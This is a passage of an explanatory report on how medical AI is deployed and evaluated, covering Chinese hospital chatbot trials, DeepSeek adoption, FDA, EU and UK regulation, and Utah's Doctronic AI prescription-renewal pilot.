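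Few patients refuse to be recorded. Fewer than 10% did in the UCLA trial, and only 22 people, or 0.08%, did in the Wisconsin trial. The two trials may have counted refusals differently, and a doctor who expects a patient to say no may never ask. Refusals have little effect on the comparison of writing time, because the trials timed notes from all visits, recorded or not. But they leave less evidence on how scribes handle the conversations that patients most want to keep private.

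Mental health providers increasingly record visits, and both patients and practitioners have raised privacy concerns, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). A patient may agree to the recording and then say less. If someone leaves out suicidal thoughts because a phone is recording, the note will be shorter and quicker to write, and the time saved will count as a benefit in a trial that measures writing time.

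## Chatbots in Chinese hospitals, in routine use and in a randomized trial

US hospitals use language models mostly to write notes, but many of China's leading hospitals also wanted help with diagnosis. In early 2025, they began installing models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and adapt for free. Most of these hospitals published no evidence that they had tested the models first. During the same weeks, researchers at two hospitals in western China were testing a different chatbot in a randomized trial with more than 2,000 patients.

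### DeepSeek in the top 100 hospitals

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and official social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. By late June 2025, 48 of them had announced 58 DeepSeek systems. The first announcement came on 10 February, less than four weeks after the model's release, and within a month 33 hospitals had announced 37 systems. The first study of DeepSeek's performance in health care appeared on 28 February, and only one more followed before April.

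Counts that include other hospitals are higher. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reports a count of at least 300 hospitals by early March 2025, and the newsletter China Innovation Watch puts the number above 700. All these figures are for installations, and a hospital can install a system that few of its doctors use.

Jiang and colleagues also compared what hospitals wanted the software for with what 27 published studies had tested.

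| Task | Hospital systems (58) | Published studies (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 60% | 30% |
| Clinical documentation | 50% | 0% |
| Arranging appointments | 48% | 0% |
| Recommending treatment | 40% | 26% |
| Educating patients | 10% | 44% |

None of the studies tested a system that one of these hospitals had installed.

At least 37 of the 58 systems ran privately, under the hospital's control, and the announcements for the rest did not say where the model ran. Private hosting keeps patients' records away from DeepSeek. It also means no supplier sees errors from many hospitals together, so a fault that one hospital finds may go unnoticed at another.

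Only 21 announcements said that the hospital had assessed the system before using it. Thirteen gave a result, but none explained which cases the hospital used or how it scored them. Hospitals reported 90–100% accuracy for diagnosis, while studies that checked DeepSeek against known answers found 62–89%. The hospitals may have chosen easier cases or published only their best results. The studies are also weak evidence, because half of them used 21 cases or fewer, and with 21 cases a single answer changes the score by about five percentage points.

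### The warning in *JAMA*

In 2025 Zeng and colleagues, medical researchers in China, argued in *JAMA* that hospitals were moving too quickly. According to The Star, they warned that DeepSeek's "plausible but factually incorrect outputs" could create substantial clinical risk, and that its rapid adoption threatened privacy.

Low cost explains much of the rush to adopt DeepSeek. Caixin's *DeepSeek Integration Gives China’s Health Care Stocks Shot In the Arm* (2025) describes how free access to the code helped companies that build medical AI. Jiang and colleagues add that social media put pressure on hospitals, which did not want to seem behind the times. Supporters also pointed to large gains in efficiency. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) cites a 40-fold increase for patient follow-up, but this measures how much work staff get through and does not show whether patients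 are better off.

Jiang and colleagues accept that some hospitals may have run careful tests and kept them confidential, but they doubt that most hospitals had time to assess the model thoroughly between its release and their own announcements.

Official policy encourages the software but leaves decisions to doctors. China's 2022 rules for online medical care forbid using AI in place of a doctor or to generate prescriptions automatically. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that new guidelines for imaging research require informed consent, let participants withdraw it at any time and forbid using AI output as the final diagnosis. However, GMT8 Press' *Explore the promotion and application of medical artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostics* (2026) reports that the government has issued a notice asking community health centres to explore AI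 for diagnosis and for reviewing prescriptions in advance.

Under these rules the doctor decides, but the rules do not ensure that the doctor's check is effective. Only one of the 48 hospitals in Jiang and colleagues' review mentioned holding physicians ultimately accountable as a safeguard.

### Designing a chatbot with local people

Many Chinese patients go straight to a hospital specialist without seeing a general practitioner. The specialist then has no referral letter and only a few minutes with the patient. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before the appointment and writes a referral letter for the specialist. PreA runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, so the trial provides little evidence about how well DeepSeek works.

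The team designed PreA in two rounds with people from 11 provinces. In the first round, 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses tried to provoke harmful or biased replies, and the team revised the chatbot's instructions. In the second, the team refined PreA using simulated patients who had trouble understanding medical language. Because of this work, patients can speak instead of typing, a relative can use the chatbot for them, and PreA is designed to finish the interview within eight to ten exchanges. After the interview, it lists one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and suggests tests.

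The team also trained a version of PreA further on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. In a test with 300 simulated patients, experts rated this version's diagnoses at 2.47 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the original. The extra training had led it to copy poor practices from the clinics. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases, failed to suggest necessary tests in 39%, and adopted an unfriendly tone.

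Tao and colleagues conclude that designing a chatbot with local people works better than training it on local data. But both versions they tested were designed with local people, so the experiment shows only that training on these recordings made PreA worse. The result is still a useful warning that a model trained on a hospital's records can learn to leave out what its doctors leave out. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports that more Chinese hospitals are developing their own language models.

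### Who took part

The trial ran at two large teaching hospitals, in Guilin and in Gansu province, with 111 specialists from 24 disciplines. Researchers approached patients in the waiting room and obtained informed consent. They told patients that the study was exploratory and that PreA's advice was not a basis for treatment. Of 2,332 people assessed, 194 declined or did not qualify. The team excluded people with psychological disorders and anyone who could not communicate by mobile phone, although a carer could take part on a patient's behalf.

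Being asked in the waiting room is convenient but leaves patients little time to think, and some may worry that refusing will annoy the doctor they are about to see.

The team randomly assigned 2,138 people to use PreA alone, to use it with help from a medical assistant, or to see the specialist as usual, and analyzed 2,069 of them. In Boston a physician watched every conversation with AMIE, but the patients who used PreA alone chatted unsupervised. Their main protection was the specialist, who read PreA's report on the patient's phone and then saw the patient.

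### Shorter visits and better ratings

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 min | 4.41 min |
| Doctors' rating of the report for coordinating care (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patients' satisfaction (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.41 |

Consultation time is the most reliable of these results because it comes from the chatbot platform and hospital records. Specialists spent 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with four seconds for the usual one. When reading time is included, PreA saved them about 65 seconds per patient, or 24%, compared with 29% in the trial's headline result.

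Patients spent more time in total, because they chatted with PreA for three and a half minutes and their visits were only about 76 seconds shorter. In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) points out that PreA partly moves work from doctors to patients. Patients at these hospitals wait about half an hour anyway, so the extra minutes may matter little to them. A shorter visit is harder to count as a benefit to patients, since visits usually last less than five minutes already.

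Participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside the trial. The team did not choose the participating doctors at random, and the time PreA saved may not explain the difference. Each specialist saw on average about 12 patients who had used PreA. Saving 65 seconds on each patient frees 13 minutes, enough for three or four more visits if all 12 came in one shift. If they came over several shifts, most of the difference must have another cause, such as faster doctors being more willing to join.

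Doctors rated the reports almost two points higher with PreA, but the comparison favored PreA because without it the specialist received only the patient's age and sex. Basu notes that almost any structured report would look useful beside that, and that doctors could tell immediately which kind of report they had. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, so some of their satisfaction may reflect the extra attention.

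Patients who had a medical assistant's help did no better than those who used PreA alone. Tao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the chatbot can operate autonomously. The result shows that patients at these hospitals could manage the app without help, but not that they could safely do without a doctor, because every patient saw one.

### Did the doctors copy the chatbot?

A hurried specialist might copy PreA's diagnosis. To check for this, Tao and colleagues trained a program to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on patients who had not. The program did little better than chance, which they consider strong evidence against copying.

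Basu finds this less convincing than a direct record of when doctors accepted or rejected the chatbot's suggestions. If PreA had no detectable effect on diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, there is also no sign that it improved them. The team had shown the report on the patient's phone to make copying difficult, but a hospital that connected PreA to its record system would remove that obstacle.

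A separate analysis compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The two gave the same diagnosis in 67% of cases and openly disagreed in few, but many notes were blank. The doctors had read PreA's report first, so their agreement was not independent. Experts then rated PreA's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 and the doctors' at 2.49. These ratings excluded cases in which the two disagreed but included those in which the doctor had written nothing, so the difference mostly shows that PreA's reports were more complete than the notes of busy specialists.

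The trial did not check diagnoses against an independent standard or count repeat visits or harmful events. Basu also notes that the internet company Tencent provided computing and technical support and that the developers are discussing commercial licences.

### A second trial in which everyone used a chatbot

Many of the same researchers also tested a chatbot for people at home. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited residents of 11 provinces in March 2025 and analysed data from 2,113 of them, 59% from rural areas. All gave informed consent and consulted the chatbot, P&P Care. A randomly chosen half first received short video lessons on how to start and end a conversation, manage the time and steer the topic.

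The team had wanted to include a group receiving ordinary care but found it impractical because there were too few primary care doctors, and those they asked were reluctant to have their work recorded. Without that group, the trial could test the effect of the lessons but not of the chatbot.

Experts read the conversations without knowing who had taken the lessons and rated how well each person understood their own health needs. The average rating was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without. When participants rated their own understanding, the two groups hardly differed (3.79 and 3.72), so a survey alone would have missed the effect.

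In the Oxford experiment, many people left out important symptoms and then failed to use the correct suggestions they received. Li and colleagues' lessons may help people report their symptoms more fully, since conversations became longer and more complete. The trial did not follow what people did afterwards, so it cannot show whether the lessons help them use correct suggestions. Rural residents, who have the fewest doctors, gained less than people in towns.

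To compare the chatbot with doctors, the team collected 110 recordings from clinics and 110 online consultations. Experts rated the diagnoses at 4.13 for P&P Care with the lessons, 2.86 for the clinic doctors and 2.30 for the online doctors. The clinic and online patients were not part of the randomization, and the source of each conversation was easy to recognise. Clinic doctors also examined the patient in 39% of visits, and transcripts show little of what they found.

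Li and colleagues report no hallucinations in the chatbot's replies. Unlike Stanford in its check of ChatEHR, they had no patient record to compare each claim with, so errors would have been harder to find.

### What 16 nurses noticed

In another randomized trial, nurses at a blood disease hospital in Tianjin worked for six months with a chatbot that educates patients about their illness. They introduced patients to the chatbot, read the conversations afterwards and corrected mistakes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, interviewed all 16 nurses after the trial finished collecting data.

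The nurses answered fewer repeated questions, a saving that a usage log could capture. They also described problems that would be hard to see in one:

- One patient was reluctant to use the chatbot because he could not type and read poorly. People like him leave no conversation to analyse and no rating.
- Newly admitted patients often did not know what to ask. A short conversation could mean that the patient was satisfied or that the patient was lost.
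- Some answers were sound in general but did not fit the patient's situation, and the nurse had to revise them. One nurse worried about what would happen if staff forgot to check.
- Nurses spent less time face to face with patients, although they could spot some problems only in person.

They also learned from reading the conversations that patients asked the chatbot about their chances of survival, a question that one nurse said patients would never ask the staff. A hospital that only counted conversations would miss that these patients were afraid.

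Checking the chatbot's answers was hardest for inexperienced nurses. One with two years' experience said she needed more professional knowledge to judge whether they were correct. Patients who had used the chatbot also asked more questions, some unexpected. Senior staff may therefore need to supervise software that is meant to relieve junior staff.

These are the impressions of nurses at one hospital who had helped deliver the chatbot, and the interviewer had helped coordinate the trial. Tang and colleagues did not interview patients. Interviews can reveal that a problem exists, but to know how serious it was, the hospital would still have to count how often nurses corrected the chatbot's answers.

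### Why Tao and colleagues could recruit so quickly

PreA's trial enrolled about 180 people a week, while three or four a week completed a chat with AMIE in Boston. The Chinese hospitals had crowded waiting rooms, and the chatbot gave patients something to do while they waited. Because the specialist took over within the hour, the team didn't need a physician to watch each chat.

The outcomes were also quick to collect, because each patient's part in the study ended with a questionnaire after the consultation. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, by contrast, research assistants had to phone patients for two weeks.

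Time is also easier to study than rare errors. For an average, the usual sample size formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

where σ is the spread of consultation times (about 2.5 minutes) and d is the difference to detect. For the 1.27 minutes that PreA saved, n is about 62 patients per group. The trial had about 690. Suppose instead that specialists missed a serious diagnosis in 5% of patients. With 690 per group, the trial could reliably have detected an improvement only if PreA cut that rate to about 2.2%. A trial of this size was more than large enough to show that visits became shorter, but too small to detect a modest effect on patients' safety.

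### Finding a comparison group after adoption

Tao and colleagues began recruiting on 8 February 2025, two days before the first DeepSeek announcement in Jiang and colleagues' review. Patients without a chatbot are becoming harder to find. Xinhua's *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (2026) describes AI assistants spreading through community health centres. The National Health Commission (2025) has issued a policy to promote and regulate AI in health care nationwide. Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*, which implements that policy, sets a goal of large-scale use of AI-assisted diagnosis and decision support in the region by 2028.

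Once a hospital has given the software to everyone, researchers have to take it away from some doctors to form a control group. Those doctors may object, and they can open a free chatbot on their own phones instead. An ethics committee may hesitate to approve removing a tool that has become normal care, even if no trial has shown that it helps.

A trial would need many more patients if doctors in the control group used chatbots unofficially. For example, a trial of a tool that cuts treatment failures from 2% to 1.5% needs about 10,800 patients per group if no doctors in the control group use such a tool. If the doctors of half the control patients use an equally good tool anyway, failures in that group fall to 1.75%. This halves the difference the trial has to detect, so it needs about 40,000 patients per group.

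Researchers can still compare two versions of a tool, as Li and colleagues did, or test whether doctors do better if they write down their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. Such trials can improve how hospitals use AI, but they cannot show whether patients would be better off without it, because any harm common to both groups would not show up as a difference between them.

Some hospitals that have installed DeepSeek may still have departments where doctors rarely open it. Comparing those departments with ones that use it often would be misleading, since they probably differ in other ways. Staggering the start in random order, as in the Wisconsin scribe trial, would allow a better comparison. Xinjiang's plan runs until 2028, so health officials there could do this by drawing lots to decide which counties receive the software first and recording the same patient outcomes in every county.

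## What regulators require before a system meets patients

Most of the hospitals in the earlier cases decided for themselves how much to test a language model before using it. A regulator can require evidence first if the software counts as a medical device. That depends more on what the maker sells it for than on the model itself. In US law, a device is a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A doctor asking ChatGPT about a rash does not make it a device, but a company that sold the same model to diagnose rashes would probably be selling one.

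### The US exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, explains how the agency interprets a 2016 law that exempts some software from this regulation. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of the law's conditions. The table applies these conditions to two invented hospital tools. One recommends treatments to cancer doctors, and the other warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

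| The software must | Treatment adviser | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images or signals from monitors and laboratory devices | Reads the patient's notes | Reads continuous signals from bedside monitors |
| Display or analyse ordinary medical information, such as records and guidelines | Compares the notes with treatment guidelines | Also uses the monitor signals |
| Support a clinician's decision about care | Lists suitable treatments for the doctor to choose from | Tells staff to act immediately |
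| Let the clinician check the basis for its advice | Shows the guideline passages behind each option | Gives a risk score without reasons |
| **Result** | Probably exempt | Device |

*FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, similarly advises developers to expect device rules if their software issues time-critical directives or doesn't show its logic. Tools for patients and caregivers are generally devices too, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. A patient-facing chatbot like AMIE would therefore have trouble qualifying for the exemption. Penda's AI Consult, which advises clinicians and gives reasons, would be more likely to qualify if a US clinic bought it.

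The January guidance relaxed one point. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's commissioner presented the change as cutting unnecessary regulation of AI. But *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment. The law firm Covington (2026) does not consider it a fundamental deregulatory shift.

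The fourth condition relies on clinicians to check the advice when they are able to. Such checking is a weak safeguard for language models, since most doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed serious errors in drafts they were free to correct. A model can also produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Source passages are better because the doctor can read them, but they do not show what the model left out.

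### What device status requires

The evidence the FDA asks for depends on the device's risk. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually must show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often by testing it on past data without running a trial. A device with no such predecessor needs its own review, and the highest-risk devices usually need clinical studies.

A company testing an unapproved device on patients needs an ethics board's approval and, if the device poses a significant risk, the FDA's permission. Patients must normally consent, though since 2024 boards have been able to waive consent in some minimal-risk studies. A project that a hospital would have called quality improvement can therefore become regulated research if the system counts as a device.

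The FDA had not authorised any chatbot by July 2026, according to an agency spokesperson cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agency has discussed generative AI at length but has not issued specific rules for it. Its digital health advisers met in November 2024 to consider how to evaluate devices whose answers vary and may be made up, and met again a year later to consider chatbots for mental health.

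In September 2025 the agency also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices after release, including how to detect a decline and what should trigger a new evaluation. The request imposed no duty on manufacturers. The FDA already lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned updates and the tests each one must pass. That could help with a problem like Penda's, where the underlying model was out of date before the trial results appeared, but only if the manufacturer can predict how the model will change.

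### European rules on testing with patients

The European Union has no equivalent of the broad US exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information used to make diagnosis or treatment decisions is usually at least a class IIa device, so an independent certification body has to assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Hospitals can build devices for their own patients without this certification only if they meet certain conditions, one of which is that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

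Testing an uncertified device on patients to show that it is safe and works is a clinical investigation. The sponsor must submit a plan to the national authority, obtain an ethics committee's approval and each participant's informed consent, arrange compensation for injuries, and report serious adverse events. The EU's rules for medicines allow simpler consent in some cluster trials, but its device rules have no such provision. A trial that randomized doctors to use an uncertified diagnostic tool would therefore still need each patient's informed consent.

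The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It classes medical AI as high-risk if an outside body must certify it as a device, and does the same for systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

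The Act lets developers test the listed high-risk systems in real conditions before the systems meet those requirements. A developer needs an approved testing plan and participants' informed consent, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. A triage system whose advice a nurse can overrule fits that last condition, but one that tells a caller at home to wait until morning does not. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. For medical devices, the rules on clinical investigations still apply.

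### Britain's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock in 2024 to work out with manufacturers how to test medical AI. It is a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out new products under a regulator's supervision. Taking part does not mean a product is approved.

Two products in the first round used language models. Philips entered software that writes the concluding summary of a radiology report, and the British company Automedica entered SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The work relied largely on workshops, synthetic data and past records, so the lessons were mostly about test methods. Synthetic reports can include rare errors on demand, but clinicians have to confirm that the reports resemble real ones. Basing a model's answers on a fixed set of guidelines reduces hallucinations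 but does not eliminate them.

A second round of the Airlock began in autumn 2025 and included Tortus, which makes an AI scribe. National Health Service guidance treats scribes that summarise a consultation as likely medical devices, whereas US suppliers generally sell them without FDA review. The MHRA has also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for medical AI, and the commission uses the Airlock's findings. So far, the Airlock has done more to help the regulator learn what to ask of manufacturers than to produce evidence about patients.

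### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has gone further by letting a company use AI on patients under a temporary legal waiver. Doctronic, a US company that runs a medical chatbot, renews existing prescriptions there for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs. A renewal has five steps:

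1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
3. The chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.
4. The software approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist receives the renewal with a label saying that it came from an AI system, and can refer it to a doctor.

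The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Patients must agree to take part and can ask for a human doctor at any point.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the company's software renews a prescription. It also promises not to discipline a doctor whose name appears on a renewal but who relied on the software and never dealt with the patient. Federal law and privacy law still apply. The waiver lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to a year. Either side can end it at any time.

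### How many cases doctors review

Doctors' oversight decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

Accounts of these phases differ. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, whereas the signed agreement requires this only for the first 250 patients overall. The drug list has at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, doctors would see an average of only 1.3 patients per drug, and might see hardly anyone taking one of the riskier drugs, such as a blood thinner.

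By the rule of three, finding no dangerous renewals in 250 reviews would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2% (3 ÷ 250). If there were still none after all 1,250 reviews, the limit would be 0.24%, or 24 dangerous renewals in every 10,000.

The later sampling would rarely catch such cases. If the service handled 5,000 renewals a month and five were dangerous, a random 10% sample would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. A 5% sample would have a 77% chance. Doctronic would depend on its automatic checks, pharmacists and patients' complaints to find the cases that sampling missed.

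### The first five months

Utah published early results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports them as percentages, which would work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| Decision | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| of which the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| of which neither of two doctors agreed | about 22 |
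| Software did not recommend renewal | 280 |
| of which the doctor agreed | 193 |
| of which the doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

When the first doctor wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raised agreement from 91% to 97%. This method can only raise the figure, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first doctor approved. Some of those approvals may have been mistakes, especially if the first doctor trusted the software's recommendation.

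The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information that the software had collected, so they might not have known about a symptom if the chatbot had failed to ask about it. The state has since started an independent review. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. As with the model graders for HealthBench, that is a weak standard if the doctors often disagree.

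Doctronic's contract also names the measures without setting a minimum level of agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce was stricter with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, and requires it to exceed 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's figures would fall short of 98% by either method of counting.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, nobody had told the office of a serious incident. Doctronic rated disagreements between doctors and the software as posing moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of benefit for later phases. Even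 those measures may not show a benefit, because the agreement includes no comparison group.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor had to approve every renewal. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it would review 10% of cases in the second phase, far fewer than the signed agreement requires. By October, Doctronic was one of four AI pilots in the state (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

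### Who is liable for a bad renewal

Suppose a patient taking a blood thinner develops a stomach ulcer, the software renews the drug and the patient bleeds. The waiver does not stop the patient from suing Doctronic, and the company has agreed to protect the state agencies from claims arising from its work. The waiver protects the doctor named on the prescription from discipline by the licensing division, but not necessarily from a lawsuit.

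A court would still have to decide what standard to apply. It could ask whether the software did what a careful doctor would have done, or whether it was a defective product. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law who sits on Utah's health AI advisory group, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled such questions, mostly because few people have brought these claims. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, which makes it more likely that an injured patient could collect damages, though the patient would still have to prove the case.

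A new EU directive on defective products will make defects in software, including AI, easier to prove. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the product was defective when the evidence shows that this is likely.

### Objections from doctors

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, since patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. They also wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months.

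The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was mainly concerned about what would happen without that review. The state later formed a working group with the board, and Doctronic removed several drugs from its list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

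Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that the evidence came in the wrong order. Doctronic's main study before launch compared its diagnoses with doctors' in 500 online urgent care visits, a different task from renewing prescriptions. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) also argues that the software meets the FDA's definition of a device. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of medical practice, which the states regulate. When Bressman wrote in April, the FDA had not commented publicly, and a bill to let AI prescribe with a state's approval was still in committee in Congress.

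Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that accepting one use of AI can quickly lead to many more. According to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), Utah authorised an AI system in October to issue first-time acne prescriptions, with doctors reviewing every case. Doctronic's agreement had ruled out new prescriptions a year earlier.

### Does delay also harm patients?

Supporters of the pilot argue that waiting for better evidence also harms patients. Fortune (2026) reports that Utah officials want to prevent lapses in medication and relieve overstretched doctors, particularly in rural areas. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) calls the pilot "sorely needed" because so little data exists on how AI performs in real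 settings.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. If deaths follow the same proportion, that difficulty causes 37,500 of them a year. But the 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and a renewal service does not help them much. Nobody has measured how many of the rest would take their pills if renewals were easier.

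The argument is strongest when the alternative to AI is no care. A patient whose prescription has run out and who cannot see a doctor for weeks may be safer with an imperfect check than with none. The argument is weaker for removing the doctor's review, because patients in the first phase already get their renewals online. Reviewing each case costs Doctronic money and limits how fast it can grow, but patients don't have to wait long if the company employs enough doctors.

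Bressman replies that companies will set their own benchmarks and "deploy first while promising to study performance later". Before release, a company needs good evidence to sell its product, but afterward it has less reason to run a trial, which costs money and may produce an unwelcome result. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that companies may gain in the short term by moving ahead of the evidence, but risk losing the public's trust.

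Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, but the objection about incentives would hold even if no doctor stood to lose income.

The FDA has faced this problem with drugs it approves on early evidence if the company promises to confirm the benefit in a later trial. Some companies took years to do so. To reduce such delays, Congress in 2022 let the agency require that the trial be under way before approval. Utah could set similar conditions for extending its waiver. Doctronic would have to reach a stated level of agreement with independent doctors and have begun comparing its patients with those who renew their prescriptions in the usual way.
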